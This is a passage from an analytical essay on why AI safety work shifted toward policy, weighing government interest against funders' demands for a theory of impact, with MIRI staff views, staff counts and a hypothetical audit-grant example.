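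A MIRI employee later gave a reason to doubt that the organisation would choose its work to suit funders. In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, the employee said the organisation wanted to avoid doing only projects with "clearly legible short chains" of cause and effect, so donors who wanted a specific, predictable product should give it less. A critic replied that other organisations had to tell effectiveness-minded funders which past projects had worked, how they knew, and what those projects showed about the next ones. Those requirements are close to a demand for impact, and MIRI was willing to lose donations rather than plan its work around them.

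One MIRI staff member disagreed with the move. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and wanted more technical work that could support safety standards. She expected more impact from influencing decision makers at AI companies than from hoping for major regulation within one to three years. MIRI was very pessimistic about alignment, but that pessimism did not lead everyone there to the same conclusion.

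An outside commenter worried about a growing push toward policy across the field. He thought perhaps 10 to 20 people had ever tried original approaches to alignment, and that many of them shared the same assumptions. He therefore considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was too hard. He compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when researchers spent decades looking for a substance that did not exist.

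MIRI, PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign to halt or restrict advanced AI, had 35 non-technical FTEs between them in McAleese's 2025 count, or 18 percent of the staff at non-technical organisations founded since 2023. People elsewhere may also have chosen policy because they thought time was short, so this belief could have had more influence than the count suggests. But most MATS applicants still chose technical research, which suggests that few newcomers had given up on it.

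### Two ways government interest could act

Suppose a think tank asks for a grant in 2022 to design independent audits of powerful AI models. The funder turns it down because no government seems likely to require audits. In June 2026 two members of Congress publish a draft law, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, that would require the largest developers to undergo such audits twice a year. The think tank resubmits the proposal and gets the grant.

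In this example, the proposed law can create a job even if it never passes, because it makes the think tank's theory of impact more believable. Someone may soon need the audits the think tank designs. The funder's demand for impact is still part of the cause, since a funder that never asked how the audits would be used might have approved the proposal in 2022. But if Congress passes the law and a federal agency hires people to enforce it, those jobs will exist whether or not any philanthropist cares about theories of impact.

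Both seem to have happened. The European AI Office and the British institute created jobs directly. Funders' statements are some evidence for the other route. Berger and Oehlsen list particular bills, including SB 53, among the policy work they find valuable, whereas in 2020 Muehlhauser could not produce a list of goals. But Berger and Oehlsen attribute the change in their field to four developments, only one of which is mainly about governments. The others are faster progress in AI, wider agreement about the worst risks, and new experimental evidence of those risks.

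People also seem to have become optimistic about policy before many of the jobs appeared. When 80,000 Hours revised its governance advice in 2023, it knew of few openings in outside auditing, but it encouraged readers to prepare for that work, noting that governments might one day require the tests that AI companies were then allowing voluntarily.

Government interest can also change what people do without a new vacancy or a funder's approval. MIRI's leaders changed their plans because they saw that officials were listening. In a staff count, someone who left a technical job for that reason would look the same as someone who left because a funder had rejected their research.

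Records of who paid for each new job would be a useful start. Government-funded jobs would count toward the direct route, but grant-funded jobs could belong to either route, since a charity may pay a fellow to fill a gap that a congressional office has identified. Repeat applications would help more. If a funder rejected a policy project before 2023 and later approved nearly the same plan, its notes could show whether it changed its decision because of a new bill or because it had more money.

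The most informative comparison would be between funders that press applicants for a theory of impact and funders that don't. For example, policy might receive 30 percent of each group's AI safety money in 2022, then 50 percent from the first group and 35 percent from the second in 2024. If the two groups were otherwise similar and saw similar applications, government interest would account for 5 points of the first group's 20-point increase, and the funders' demands would account for the other 15. If policy's share had instead risen to 50 percent in both groups, the demands would have added nothing.
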